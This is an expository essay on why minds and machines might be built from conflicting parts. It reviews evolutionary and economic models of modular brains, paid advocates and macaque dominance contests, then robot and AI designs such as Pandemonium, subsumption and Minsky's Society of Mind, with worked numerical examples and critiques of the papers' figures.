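At first, every module in both designs favours the best action. In each period, a mutation moves one module's preferred action further from the best one with small probability $q$, and an earlier mutation reverses with probability no larger than $q$. Offspring inherit the mutations, and an animal with more than a fixed number of them dies. Otherwise, a mutation reduces survival and fertility only if it changes what the animal does.

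In the unitary design every mutation changes what the animal does. In the divided design, no single mutation does. If one adviser mutates, the other still recommends the best action and the supervisor chooses it. If the supervisor mutates, it has two identical recommendations to choose from. With $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ mutations in the three modules, the numbers that count are

$$\text{unitary: } m_1 + m_2 + m_3 \qquad \text{divided: at most } \max(m_1, m_2, m_3)$$

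If the three modules have 2, 1 and 0 mutations, for example, all three mutations count in the unitary design and at most two count in the divided one. The number in the divided design depends on how the mutations are distributed among the supervisor and the two advisers. In the paper's numerical example, a supervisor with no mutations chooses the adviser with one mutation over the adviser with two, so only one counts. A supervisor with one mutation falls between the adviser with none and the adviser with two, but is closer to the adviser with two, so two count.

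### How large the advantage is

The first proposition is that in a stable environment a population with the divided design grows faster in the long run, whatever its starting size. It assumes that animals mate with others of their own type, that both designs mutate equally often, and that the divided design uses no more energy than the unitary one. The proof compares two tables, one for each design, that list how many animals of each type in the next period come from each type in the current period. Every entry for the divided design is at least as large as the matching entry for the unitary design, and some are larger, which guarantees faster growth.

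The divided design's advantage can't be larger than the mutation rate. Unmutated unitary animals pass on their design intact to a share $1 - q$ of their offspring, so their population grows at least $1 - q$ times as fast as one that never mutates. A divided population using the same energy can't grow faster than one that never mutates. In the paper's example, $q$ is one in 10,000 and each mutation that counts reduces the number of offspring by 2 per cent. The divided population then gains about 0.007 per cent per generation on the unitary one, and would take about 10,000 generations to double its relative size. If the unitary design used slightly less energy, and so had 0.01 per cent more offspring, its population would outgrow the divided one.

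The assumption about energy matters a great deal. Bisin and Iantchev defend it by citing an estimate that signalling between neurons uses more than three quarters of the brain's energy, which suggests that densely connected systems use more energy. But the two networks in their illustration have twelve nodes each and differ by a single link. Removing that link wouldn't save much energy, and it's hard to see why adding it would make every harmless mutation harmful.

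### When the environment changes

In the second proposition, the environment switches at random between two states. The unitary system can detect the difference between them, but the difference is slightly too small for the divided system, which keeps doing what suits the first state. Bisin and Iantchev call the ability to respond to small differences precision. They prove that the divided system still grows faster if its precision is above a critical value, and that the unitary system grows faster if the divided one is imprecise enough.

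This proof requires the divided design to use strictly less energy. Suppose the saving gives it 3 per cent more offspring. If failing to respond in the second state reduces its offspring by 2 per cent, it stays ahead of the unified design in both states. If the reduction is 10 per cent and the states alternate, it falls about 4.5 per cent behind every two generations. Without any energy saving, only its resistance to mutation could offset the loss, and that could make up for a loss of about one part in 10,000.

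### Conflict as a hedge

The third proposition, on conflict, also assumes that some mutations are beneficial, because an action that is wrong in one state can be better in the other. When the environment changes without the divided animals detecting it, animals with those mutations become more common, and when it changes back they become rarer. Bisin and Iantchev conclude that no type ever takes over the population, so there will always be many animals whose advisers disagree and many whose actions don't suit the current state. They describe this conflict as a way for the population to diversify. If all of an animal's modules favour the action that suits the current state, its descendants may need several mutations to adapt to a new one, whereas the descendants of an animal with a dissenting adviser may need only one.

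Hedging can work in some populations. Suppose wet and dry years alternate, and one way of acting yields an average of 2 offspring in wet years and 0.5 in dry years, while another yields the reverse. A line of animals that always acts the same way multiplies by 2 × 0.5 = 1 every two years, so it never grows. If every parent instead has offspring of both kinds in equal numbers, the line multiplies by 1.25 every year, or about 1.56 every two years. But in Bisin and Iantchev's model, offspring act as their parents did except for rare mutations, so an equal mixture of the two pure lines also multiplies by 1 every two years and doesn't grow. Bisin and Iantchev prove that the shares of different types rise and fall, but not that a conflicted animal has more descendants than an unconflicted one.

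Their numerical example suggests that it doesn't. The states alternate every generation, and an animal can take the best action for the first state, the best for the second, or one in between. Each step away from the best action reduces the number of offspring by 2 per cent. Over two generations, each of the first two actions loses nothing in one generation and 3.96 per cent in the other, while the middle action loses 2 per cent in both. The totals are the same, so no action has an advantage over the full cycle, and the variety in the population comes from mutation.

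The paper reports that 63 per cent of animals have conflicting modules in a stable environment and 78 per cent when the states alternate. These figures seem to be wrong because the calculation finds how many distant descendants an animal of each type can expect, relative to the others, instead of how common each type is. (It uses the left eigenvector of a matrix whose rows list inflows, where it needs the right one.) The rules of the example imply about 47 per cent in the stable environment and 68 per cent in the alternating one. Both of these figures include animals whose advisers agree with each other but not with the supervisor. In the stable environment, the advisers disagree with each other in just under a third of animals.

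By the published numbers, an unmutated animal in the stable environment can expect about 45 per cent more distant descendants than an animal with one mutation, because the mutated animal's line is closer to harmful mutations. When the states alternate, an animal with three mutations can expect about half as many as an unmutated one, and this is almost the same whether its modules conflict or all favour the same wrong action. So in this example conflict is a side effect of mutations and has no value as a hedge. It might have some value if each state lasted for many generations, since lines that needed fewer mutations to adapt could then take over before the state changed back.

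Conflict in the stable environment resembles constructive neutral evolution, in which complexity can build up through steps that are not adaptive. Arlin Stoltzfus proposed this framework in 1999, and *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) reviews it. Similarly, a damaged adviser can persist in Bisin and Iantchev's model because the supervisor never follows its advice. Repairing the adviser would remove the conflict and leave the animal slightly better off. The divided structure is good design under their assumptions, but the conflict is damage that the structure can withstand.

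All three propositions also assume that animals mate with their own type. For random mating, the paper gives only a sufficient condition, which applies near a steady state. The fertility of divided animals, multiplied by the share of their males without mutations, must exceed the fertility of unitary animals. That share is about 53 per cent in the stable example, so divided animals would need almost twice as many offspring as unitary ones to meet it. The result might hold even when the condition isn't met, but the paper doesn't show that it does.

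### Wants in place of knowledge

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, argue that internal conflict can be useful because of a different limit, on how much knowledge evolution can build into an animal. Evolution can fairly easily produce a taste for carrots, because animals with useful tastes leave more descendants. Building in an understanding of vitamin A would be vastly harder, and no animal could work out how particular nutrients affect its births quickly enough for the knowledge to be useful.

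In their model, an animal accepts or rejects an option, such as a meal, and then either succeeds or fails, where success might mean surviving long enough to reproduce. It receives a signal about its chance of success if it accepts and another about its chance if it rejects. It has to use the same rule to turn every signal into a belief, however reliable the signal is. Evolution can't tailor the rule to each situation, but it can attach a liking $y$ to the act of accepting, on a scale where success is worth 1. If the animal believes that accepting would raise its chance of success by $\delta$, it accepts when $y + \delta > 0$. Writing $\Delta$ for the true difference in the chance of success, the best liking satisfies

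$$E[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0$$

So the animal should be indifferent exactly when accepting and rejecting are equally good on average. If its beliefs are correct when it is indifferent, the best level of liking is zero. Such an animal would want only success and would eat because it understood that food helps.

In one of Bisin and Iantchev's examples, rejecting an option always gives a one in three chance of success, and accepting it gives a chance that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The animal observes the chance from accepting exactly, but its signal about the chance from rejecting is pure noise. Without any liking for the option, it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The best liking is 1/3, which raises this to 52.5 per cent. An animal that knew both chances would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time.

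Conflict arises because the same liking has to guide choices in situations where the animal's beliefs are not equally reliable. A hunter who thinks a trip is too dangerous is quite likely to be right, because he can observe the game and weather, which change quickly. He is less likely to be right that food is plentiful enough to skip the steak in front of him, since famine can follow many good years. A strong liking for steak would send him on dangerous hunts, and a weak one would let him leave too many steaks uneaten. Samuelson and Swinkels show that evolution can do better by combining a moderate liking with a penalty for leaving a visible steak uneaten. In one example the best liking is 1/8 and the best penalty is 1/4, so his total motivation to eat is 3/8 for a steak on the table and 1/8 for one he would have to hunt.

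Suppose a diner with these values thinks his chance of success is 0.9 if he eats salad and 0.6 if he eats steak. At home, with the steak in the freezer, salad is worth 0.9 to him and steak 0.725, so he eats salad. In a steakhouse the salad is worth only 0.65, so he eats the steak and wishes he had stayed at home. Even someone certain to resist the steak would have a reason to avoid the restaurant, because resisting is unpleasant.

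The diner has one decision process and one utility function, which depends on what is in front of him. By the definitions used here he is a unitary system, and his conflict is between what he wants in the restaurant and what he wanted when choosing where to eat. Bisin and Iantchev also point out that in Samuelson and Swinkels's model, unlike in their own, everyone in the same situation makes the same choice. But the case for conflict is stronger in Samuelson and Swinkels's model, because a hunter with the same limited beliefs but no penalty would have fewer descendants.

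The balance changes when people learn what their ancestors couldn't know. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest treating a strong urge as evidence about what worked in the past, and giving it less weight where the world has changed. An urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter made sense when famine was likely, but most people in rich countries can ignore it. Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* that evolution may also have favored separating the utilities that drive choices from the utilities people then experience. Psychologists find that the experienced utilities are routinely lower.

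### Patches on a bad design

Conflict within a mind may also be left over from earlier designs. Ely (2011), in *Kludged*, models evolution as a process that tends to improve designs through kludges, which are small changes that compensate for a basic fault without removing it. As kludges accumulate, behaviour can stay suboptimal forever, even if arbitrarily large innovations keep occurring.

A mutation that compensates for a fault can keep natural selection from removing the fault itself. Suppose an animal's eyes point 10 degrees too far left, and a later mutation turns its head 8 degrees to the right to compensate. Its gaze is now off by 2 degrees. A mutation that straightened only the eyes would leave the gaze off by 8 degrees, so natural selection would act against it. A mutation that fixed both at once would help, but Ely shows that even a steady supply of large mutations needn't lead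 to the best design.

Bisin and Iantchev accept that the conflict in their model could be called a kludge, but deny that it comes from an inefficient design. In Ely's model, by contrast, a better design exists. Evolution could join the modules in Bisin and Iantchev's model, but they argue that in sufficiently advanced organisms this would reduce growth, so selection would remove the joined design.

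## Parts that know different things: competing systems and paid advocates

Bisin and Iantchev's supervisor can take its advisers' recommendations at face value. Coordination is harder when each part knows something the others don't and would gain by exaggerating it. Alonso and colleagues study this problem in a model of a brain whose systems compete for resources, and work out how a coordinator should allocate those resources.

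### Why the best rule is a cap

Suppose someone is lifting an object while looking for a face in a crowd and listening to a conversation. A separate system handles each task. Each system needs a certain amount of some resource and performs worse the further it falls short, and there isn't enough for all three. A coordinator divides the resource, aiming for the best total performance. It knows how much the motor system needs, but only the visual and auditory systems know their own needs. Those two are selfish, meaning that each pursues only its own task, and each can discard any surplus without hurting its performance.

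The coordinator can't charge the systems for what they use, so it can only vary how much each one gets. If it gave the visual system more for reporting a greater need, the visual system would do best to exaggerate whenever it was short. In effect, the coordinator can only offer a menu of amounts, and the visual system will take what it needs, or the largest amount if it needs more than that. Gaps in the menu waste resources. If the menu offers only 10 or 20 units, a system that needs 12 will take 20 and discard 8 that the motor system could have used. The best menu is therefore a cap, which lets the visual system take any amount up to some maximum.

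The cap on one system can still depend on how much the other takes. In a version of one of the paper's examples, there are 100 units, the motor system needs all of them, and the visual and auditory needs are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The harm from a shortfall is its square, so an extra unit is worth more to a system that is further short. Suppose the auditory system takes the *h* units it needs, and call the visual system's cap *y*. The cap matters only when the visual system needs more than *y*. Its need is then (100 + *y*)/2 on average, which leaves it short by (100 − *y*)/2. The motor system is short by *h* + *y*. The best cap makes an extra unit equally valuable in both places:

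$$\frac{100 - y}{2} = h + y, \quad \text{so} \quad y = \frac{100 - 2h}{3}$$

The visual system can have up to 30 units if the auditory system needs 5, but only 20 if the auditory system needs 20 or more. Each system is guaranteed 20 units and can get more only if the other uses less than its guarantee. Up to that guarantee, each extra unit one system takes lowers the other's cap by two thirds of a unit, and the motor system gives up the remaining third.

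Alonso and colleagues show that a simple procedure can apply this rule. Suppose the coordinator releases one unit at a time, sending 20 per cent of the flow to the visual system, 20 per cent to the auditory system and 60 per cent to the motor system. If the auditory system stops after using 5 units, the coordinator sends a third of the remaining flow to the visual system and the rest to the motor system. The visual system then gets 30 units if it needs that many, as the formula requires. Neither system has to know its total need in advance, or that the other exists. Each only has to keep taking units until another one wouldn't help.

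Under this rule the person does easy tasks perfectly and hard ones badly. A coordinator that knew every system's needs would spread the shortage differently. If the auditory system needed 5 units and the visual system needed 80, the coordinator would give the auditory system nothing, because being 5 units short does little harm when the other two systems are each 40 short.

### Evidence from the brain

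Alonso and colleagues take their assumptions from neuroscience. They treat the visual system as if it cared only about its own task, because a neuron in it responds to only a few features and keeps firing as long as it detects them. Each system can have information that the coordinator lacks, because neurons have few long-distance connections and some systems receive information before others. Resources are scarce because firing uses glucose and oxygen from the blood. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, notes that the brain uses 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest and that neurons cannot store glucose.

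Studies of people doing two tasks at once offer more direct support for a coordinator. Two tasks done together activate less brain tissue than the total for each done alone, and people respond more slowly and make more mistakes. Parts of the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, are more active when people do two tasks together than when they do one, or do both in turn. People with damage to part of this region have trouble switching their attention between features. But in one of the studies, prefrontal activity was the same for two tasks as for one, and Alonso and colleagues accept that the region's role is uncertain.

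This evidence supports scarcity and some kind of coordination, but it doesn't show that the systems are selfish, because systems with a shared goal would also have to divide a limited supply. Alonso and colleagues argue that two other patterns would not appear if the systems shared a goal. One is perfect performance on easy tasks. The other is inertia, in which a system that has recently had hard tasks keeps getting extra resources for a while after its tasks become easier. Inertia occurs in their model because the coordinator uses past needs to guess present ones.

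Both patterns are weaker evidence of selfishness than they seem. Inertia comes from not knowing the other systems' needs, so unselfish systems that had to guess those needs would show it too. Perfect performance on easy tasks suggests selfishness only if a tiny shortfall does almost no harm. If it did real harm, a coordinator with full knowledge might also meet small needs in full.

### How much selfishness loses

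Selfishness makes the whole system perform worse in this model. In the example with 100 units, the total harm from shortfalls under the best caps is about 17 per cent greater than with full knowledge. If the motor system took everything, it would be about 66 per cent greater. (The paper gives rounder figures of 20 and 60 per cent.)

Now suppose the visual and auditory systems share the coordinator's goal but can't communicate. Each should take units until its own shortfall equals the shortfall it expects the motor system to have. Each expects the other to take about 17 units on average, so its best rule is to take half of whatever it needs beyond 17, and nothing if it needs less. The harm is then about 4 per cent greater than with full knowledge. In this example, systems that share a goal do better without a coordinator than selfish systems do with the best possible one.

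Alonso and colleagues defend selfish systems partly by arguing that cooperation would require more connections, or systems sophisticated enough to give up resources that others could use better. The example needs no extra connections, and "take half of what you need beyond 17" isn't a complicated rule. But to follow it, a system must know its need before it starts, which the grabbing procedure doesn't require.

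They also consider a single system for both seeing and hearing. It would know both needs and divide its share optimally between them, which ends the conflict between the two. But it would still ignore the motor system and spend every unit it got on its own tasks until it met their needs. They find that the merged system is better when seeing and hearing matter little compared with movement, and that separate systems are better when seeing and hearing matter a lot. In the second case, most of the resources go to seeing and hearing, so it's more useful for the coordinator to learn about each need separately and divert what is left over to movement.

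### Paying people to disagree

Alonso and colleagues assume that the parts conflict and look for the best way to manage them. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, go further, arguing that an organisation can gain by creating the conflict. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, summarise the argument with examples from courts and governments. Trials are meant to find the truth, but the defence lawyer's job is to defend the client. Similarly, the minister of industry speaks for industry, although the government as a whole is meant to serve the public.

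A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose a town council can widen a road, narrow it or leave it alone. Evidence for widening and evidence for narrowing each exist with probability *a*, independently of each other. If the council has evidence for only one change, it makes that change. If it has evidence for both or neither, it leaves the road alone. A search for evidence on one side always finds it if it exists, but takes effort that the searcher values at *K*. The council can't verify effort or evidence well enough to write them into a contract, so it can pay only according to the decision. It also can't fine anyone.

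Suppose *a* is 0.25 and *K* is 1. The council could hire one advocate for widening and one for narrowing, and pay each only if the council makes the change that advocate supports. The advocate for widening succeeds if there is evidence for widening and none for narrowing, which has a probability of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. A payment of 1/0.1875, or about 5.33, is just enough to make the search worthwhile. On average each advocate receives 1, so the council pays 2, which equals the value of their effort.

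The council could instead hire one neutral investigator to look for both kinds of evidence and pay *w* for either change. The table shows the investigator's options.

| Searches | Chance that the road changes | Average gain after effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One side | 0.25 | 0.25*w* − 1 |
| Both sides | 0.375 | 0.375*w* − 2 |

The second search adds only 0.125 to the chance of being paid, because it sometimes finds evidence that cancels what the first search found. The investigator will search both sides only if 0.125*w* is at least 1, so *w* must be at least 8. The council then pays 0.375 × 8 = 3 on average, one more than it would pay the two advocates. For any *a* below 0.5, the smallest payment that works and the average pay are

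$$w = \frac{K}{a(1-2a)}, \qquad \text{average pay} = \frac{2K(1-a)}{1-2a}$$

At *a* = 0.4 the investigator's average pay is 6, while the advocates still receive 2 in total. At *a* = 0.5, searching both sides gives the same chance of a change as searching one, so no payment for a change makes the second search worthwhile. Above 0.5, the second search makes a change less likely. Paying the investigator when the road is left alone wouldn't help, since the investigator could earn that money by doing nothing.

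Even the figure of 3 favors the neutral investigator, because it assumes she commits to both searches before learning the result of either. If she looked for evidence for widening first and found it, she would already be due 8, and a second search could lose her that money but not add to it. *Conflicting Tasks and Moral Hazard* (*European Economic Review*, 2011) tested a related prediction in an experiment and found that people worked on both of two conflicting tasks significantly less often when one person had both than when two people had one each.

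Beniers and colleagues show that advocates can also be expensive when evidence can arrive in stages. Suppose the evidence for each side exists half the time, and each of two rounds of searching takes effort worth 1 and finds existing evidence half the time. The first round then has a 1 in 4 chance of success, and a second round after a failed first one has a 1 in 6 chance. If an advocate's opponent finds evidence in the first round, the best she can do is restore the status quo. The council has to pay her 6 for the status quo, or she will stop searching. But she might now earn that 6 without searching, so the council has to pay her 12 if her side wins. Each advocate receives 6 on average for effort worth 1.75.

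The council can reduce this surplus from 4.25 to 0.5 by having one advocate finish both rounds before the other starts. The second advocate's pay can then depend on what the first one found. Beniers and colleagues suggest that this is one reason government budgets work in stages, with spending ministries arguing for more money before the finance ministry argues for cuts. But the decision takes longer this way.

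The case for advocates also depends on the council being unable to pay for evidence directly. If it could, it would pay a neutral investigator 4 for each piece of evidence she found. She would find each piece with a probability of 1 in 4, so she would receive an average of 1 per search and 2 in total, the same as the advocates. Finding one piece would not cancel her payment for the other, and the council would have no reason to create a conflict.

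### Stubborn monkeys

Conflict can improve a group's judgement even when nobody designs the group or pays its members. In *Conflicts of interest improve collective computation of adaptive social structures*, Brush, Krakauer and Flack (2018) modelled how pigtailed macaques work out who is powerful. Two monkeys fight repeatedly until one concludes that it will probably lose future fights. That monkey then bares its teeth at the other in peaceful encounters to signal that it accepts the lower rank. A monkey's power depends on how widely the others agree that it can win fights (*Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*), and monkeys benefit from knowing who would be a good ally.

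In the model, each monkey keeps a running tally of evidence about its opponent and gives in when the tally reaches a threshold. The tally gradually fades over time. Neuroscientists use a similar model for how neurons reach decisions. Brush and colleagues combined the monkeys' decisions into a power structure and measured how much it revealed about their true fighting abilities. They found that conflicts of interest, in which each monkey would rather not be subordinate, can make the result more accurate and benefit every monkey. Sloat's *Drama Can Result in Better Decisions, New Study on Monkey Business Shows* quotes their explanation that stronger conflicts make the monkeys more stubborn, so they take longer to decide and pool better information.

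A simpler model without the fading shows how this works. Suppose the stronger of two monkeys wins each fight with a probability of 0.6, and a monkey gives in when its losses exceed its wins by a set margin. If the margin is one, the weaker monkey gives in first 60 per cent of the time, after a single fight. If it is three, this rises to 77 per cent, after about 8 fights on average, and if it is five, to 88 per cent, after about 19. More stubborn monkeys are therefore right more often about who is stronger, but they fight much more.

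The stubbornness helps because it raises the threshold. A designer who could set the threshold directly would not need to make the monkeys want different things, but monkeys have no such designer, so their conflicting interests raise it instead. If the group would already gather enough evidence without conflict, more stubbornness would only add fights.

In other groups, conflicting interests are usually harmful. *Collective decision-making in microbes* describes bacteria that cooperate by producing an enzyme that breaks down their food. A mutant that produces less of the enzyme still benefits from what its neighbours produce, which gives it an advantage over them, so its descendants can take over and undermine the cooperation. The macaques' conflict is useful because they are pooling information, and each one's reluctance to give in improves the information it contributes.

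### Do the parts of a brain need paying?

A council has to pay its investigator because she would rather be doing something else, and it can't change that. It isn't clear that a part of a brain would rather do anything else, and the visual system doesn't get to keep the energy it saves. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* points out that, leaving aside mutations that arise during life, the cells of one body have the same evolutionary interests because they are clones. This includes cells that will never have descendants, such as neurons. The bacteria are different because a selfish lineage can outbreed its neighbours.

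Evolution can also reward outcomes, not just decisions, because it favours animals whose decisions turn out well. This removes the cancelling effect that makes the neutral investigator so expensive. Suppose the investigator shares the council's goal, and changing the road when there is evidence on both sides does harm worth 10. If she has already found evidence for widening, a second search has a 0.25 probability of preventing that harm. The search is therefore worth 2.5, more than the effort of 1, so she will do it without being paid. If the harm were less than 4, she wouldn't search again, but the council wouldn't want her to either.

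Evolution could also produce partisan parts, which want their own side to win. *Partisan Advocates*, a paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, finds that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones, but its impartial agents start out indifferent to the decision. If evolution can make one part of a brain want to find food and another want to find danger, it can presumably make some parts want the right decision, unless they lack the information, as the food and danger parts did in the one-bit example.

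This reasoning assumes that evolution can give a part any goal. It may be easier to make an animal feel relief at reaching a decision than to make it want to reach the right one. An animal that feels such relief may well stop looking for reasons once it finds one good reason to act. If two parts each got relief only from a decision in their own favour, at least one would have a reason to keep looking. That would be a case for internal advocates, but only if evolution can shape the parts' narrow wants more easily than it can tie relief to good decisions.

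The same question applies to training an artificial system. If training adjusts every part according to how well the whole system does, no part has its own effort to avoid, so none needs payment. If training rewards only definite answers, whether or not they are correct, it creates the same problem as the council's contract, and a single process could learn to avoid looking for evidence that would cancel what it already has. The trainer could then set up opposing advocates, but would usually do better to correct the reward if the trainer can check the answers.

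Stubbornness doesn't transfer well from monkeys to neurons either. *How living systems compute solutions to problems* (2018), the Santa Fe Institute's account of the macaque study, reports Brush's observation that the equations for the two are very similar "even though the neurons are not 'fighting' about power". A neural circuit can have a high threshold for deciding without any neuron having an interest in the outcome, and evolution can raise or lower that threshold directly.

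Alonso and colleagues leave open whether evolution would make brain systems selfish, cooperative or something in between. The best reason in their model to expect selfish systems is that they are easy to build. A selfish system can take what it can use and then stop, without forecasting its own needs or representing other systems' needs. It could be just a switch, like the danger part in the one-bit example.

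## Pandemonium and subsumption: machines built from competing parts

Computer scientists were designing machines from simple competing parts half a century before Alonso and colleagues modelled the brain that way. Nobody knew how to design the whole machine at once, so they wanted parts that they could add, test and replace one at a time, and weren't asking whether those parts were selfish.

### A crowd of demons

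In *Pandemonium* (1959), the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge proposed a machine for recognising patterns that its builders can't fully specify in advance. One example was a typewriter that takes dictation, which many people had tried and failed to build. He wanted the parts to work in parallel, partly because nearly independent modules are easier to modify than a machine in which every part immediately affects every other.

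He called the parts demons and arranged them in four levels. Data demons store the input and pass it on. Computational demons each measure something about it. Cognitive demons, one for each possible answer, weigh the measurements and produce a "shriek". The decision demon then picks the answer with the loudest shriek. If $d_j$ is the report of computational demon $j$, and $\lambda_{ij}$ is the weight that cognitive demon $i$ gives it, the loudness is

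$$D_i = \sum_j \lambda_{ij}\, d_j$$

The psychologist Boeree explains the scheme with the letter R, which has a vertical line, a belly and a leg. Suppose there are three computational demons, one for each of these features, and three cognitive demons, for R, P and K. Someone writes a sloppy R with a faint leg, so the computational demons report 1 for the vertical line, 0.9 for the belly and 0.3 for the leg. The table uses invented weights and also covers a neat P, for which the reports are 1, 1 and 0.

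| Cognitive demon | Weight on vertical | Weight on belly | Weight on leg | Shriek for sloppy R | Shriek for neat P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 2 |
| P | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.6 | 2 |
| K | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

The machine reads the sloppy R correctly, but the neat P produces a tie. Raising the P demon's weight on the belly from 1 to 1.2 breaks the tie, and the R demon still wins on the sloppy R, 2.2 to 1.78. If the weight were raised to 2, the P demon would win on the sloppy R, 2.5 to 2.2. The machine therefore has to test each change on many correctly labeled letters. Selfridge's method was to start with guessed weights, alter them slightly and keep the changes that improved the score.

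He also proposed revising the demons themselves. The machine discards a computational demon if every cognitive demon gives it a weight near zero, because it then hardly affects any decision. The machine makes replacements by altering a useful demon or combining two. The modular design helps because changing the P demon's weights doesn't change the shrieks of the R and K demons.

The cognitive demons compete, but the P demon isn't trying to make the answer P. If the writer darkens the leg of the sloppy R, so that the leg demon reports 1 instead of 0.3, the P demon's shriek falls from 1.6 to 0.9. A part that wanted the answer to be P would shriek at least as loudly as before. More information ends competition among parts like these demons, as it would for an unselfish danger part in the one-bit animal.

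The decision demon's rule is a simple case of winner-take-all selection, in which the strongest option alone drives the output. Mysore and Kothari, in *Mechanisms of competitive selection*, write it as

$$y_i = \begin{cases} f(x_i) & \text{if } x_i > x_j \text{ for all } j \neq i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $x_i$ is the strength of option $i$ and $y_i$ is its output. They argue that this short formula hides six separate computations. A brain has to compare the options, draw a sharp boundary between winner and losers, move that boundary as the options change, handle any pair of options, handle more than two, and produce a single output. Many models have no decision demon, and the groups of neurons that represent the options inhibit each other instead. With twenty options, that takes up to 380 one-way links, while a decision demon would need only twenty. Mysore and Kothari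 say that little is known about how real circuits do it.

Winner-take-all selection also requires a common scale for comparing options, so it depends on the kind of unity that Spurrett's argument recommends. Pandemonium has this unity because its many competing parts share one measure of value.

Mind Hacks' *Pandemonium's friendly demons* (2021) credits Pandemonium with inspiring research on neural networks, which led to modern machine learning. Most people know the design from the demons Leanne Hinton drew for a 1977 psychology textbook. Oxford University Press' *Sensation & Perception, 4e* includes a simplified version that students can click through, and attributes the design's fame partly to a resemblance to the primate brain that scientists noticed later.

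### Robots in layers

Gat (1998) recounts in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that most robot builders in the mid-1980s divided the control system into sensing, planning and execution. Information passes through these parts in sequence, so the robot can't do anything until all of them work. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Rodney Brooks (1986) divided the system by behaviour instead. Level 0 keeps the robot from touching anything, level 1 makes it wander, and level 2 makes it explore places it can see in the distance. His list goes up to level 7, at which the robot would reason about how objects behave, but he had built only levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2.

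A builder gets the lowest layer, level 0, working, debugs it thoroughly and never alters it again. The builder then adds the next layer on top, and the robot works at every stage. All the layers run at once on small processors that send each other short messages along wires. The processors have no shared memory or central controller, and messages often get lost.

A higher layer can interfere with a lower one in two ways. It can inhibit a module, blocking the module's outgoing messages for a set time, or it can suppress a module's input, replacing the incoming messages with its own.

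Suppose there is a box 2 metres north-east of the robot. On level 0, the Feelforce module treats every object the sonar detects as pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance. If the push is strong enough, another level 0 module, Runaway, commands the wheels to drive south-west, directly away from the box. But the Wander module on level 1, which picks a new heading about every ten seconds, has picked north, and the wheels can't go both ways.

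A module called Avoid, also on level 1, adds the push from level 0 to the heading from Wander. If we give the heading a strength of 1 and the box a push of 1 divided by the square of the distance in metres, the push at 2 metres is 1/4, and the sum points 12° west of north. At 1 metre the push is 1, and the sum points 67.5° west of north. Avoid sends the new heading to the Turn module, where it suppresses the commands that Runaway keeps sending, so they don't reach the wheels.

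Level 0's Collide module still checks for objects dead ahead and can halt the robot during a move. If Avoid stops sending headings, the suppression expires and Runaway's commands get through again. The forces add up like the heat flows in the room with the heater and the air conditioner, but the robot adds them in a message, before its motors use any power.

The arrangement can also fail to produce any action. With level 2 running, a sonar error sometimes made the robot choose a goal on the far side of a wall. As it approached, the goal's pull and the wall's push nearly cancelled, Avoid did not respond to the tiny remainder, and the robot sat still. A level 2 module then detected that the robot had been idle for a few seconds and started a search for somewhere else to go, which broke the deadlock without any information about its cause.

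Brooks reports that the robot wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for some hours without hitting anything, although he notes that the moving obstacles had "been careful to move slowly". He concluded that a mobile robot needs no central control module. The robot does run without one, but the designer had already decided which layer should override the others by choosing where to attach the wires.

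### What went wrong as layers multiplied

Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone tested the design and reported in 1991 that the layers were not modular enough. Upper layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, so designers can't work on them separately, and a small change at the bottom can mean redesigning the whole controller. In the example of the robot and the box, if someone doubled the strength of the push in level 0, perhaps to make the robot more cautious, the box at 2 metres would turn the robot 29° instead of 12°, although nobody had changed level 1. Three layers form only three pairs that might interfere with each other, but all eight of Brooks's levels would form 28.

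Fixed priorities cause trouble even in simple robots. Course notes from the University of Auckland describe a robot that clears rubbish from a floor using a numbered list of behaviours, in which higher numbers override lower ones. According to the notes, the list needs a few refinements. For example, if a touch sensor comes on while the robot is heading for something to pick up, there is probably furniture in the way, so the touch should take priority over the approach. But the designer may want touch to have less priority at the rubbish basket, where some contact is harmless. Each exception makes the priorities depend more on the situation, and the designer has to anticipate every situation. Spurrett's objection to ranking drives once and for all applies here too.

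Subsumption's lack of memory and central control also made it hard for robots to learn complex actions, build detailed maps or use language. Gat's alternative has fast reactive behaviours at the bottom, a slow planner at the top, and a middle layer that decides which behaviours to run. Layered reactions did well in cheaper machines such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which relies on simple behaviours that override one another. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, began selling it in 2002.

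### Minsky's quarrelling agencies

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky described the mind as a large collection of simple agents, none of which is intelligent by itself. Groups of agents form agencies, and some agencies supervise others. In a child playing with blocks, an agency called Play supervises Builder, which makes towers, and Wrecker, which knocks them down. Play also competes with other agencies, such as those for eating and sleeping.

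Minsky suggested that the longer Builder and Wrecker disagree, the weaker Play becomes against its rivals. No agent, including Play, works out a compromise between them. He called this the principle of non-compromise. Suppose Play starts with a strength of 10 and loses 1 for every second of unresolved conflict, while Eat has a steady strength of 6. After four seconds the two are equal, and soon afterwards the child leaves the blocks to find food.

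The rule limits how long conflicts last, which is useful when compromise would be worse than either option. A child who builds a tower with one hand while knocking it down with the other gets little of the satisfaction of either. The rule also directs control towards agencies that can use it, because an agency that can't settle on what to do with the hands has less use for them.

But the length of a conflict is a poor guide to how much its subject matters. Suppose a deer detects a wolf, and the parts of its Flee agency disagree about whether to run left or right. Under Minsky's rule, Flee would weaken as the disagreement continued, and Graze might take over. A better rule would pick a direction at random, since either is better than grazing. The principle works for play, where a child can safely switch to something else, but it could be disastrous in an emergency unless something limits how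 fast an urgent agency weakens. Minsky offered the principle as a hypothesis and didn't test it in a working system.

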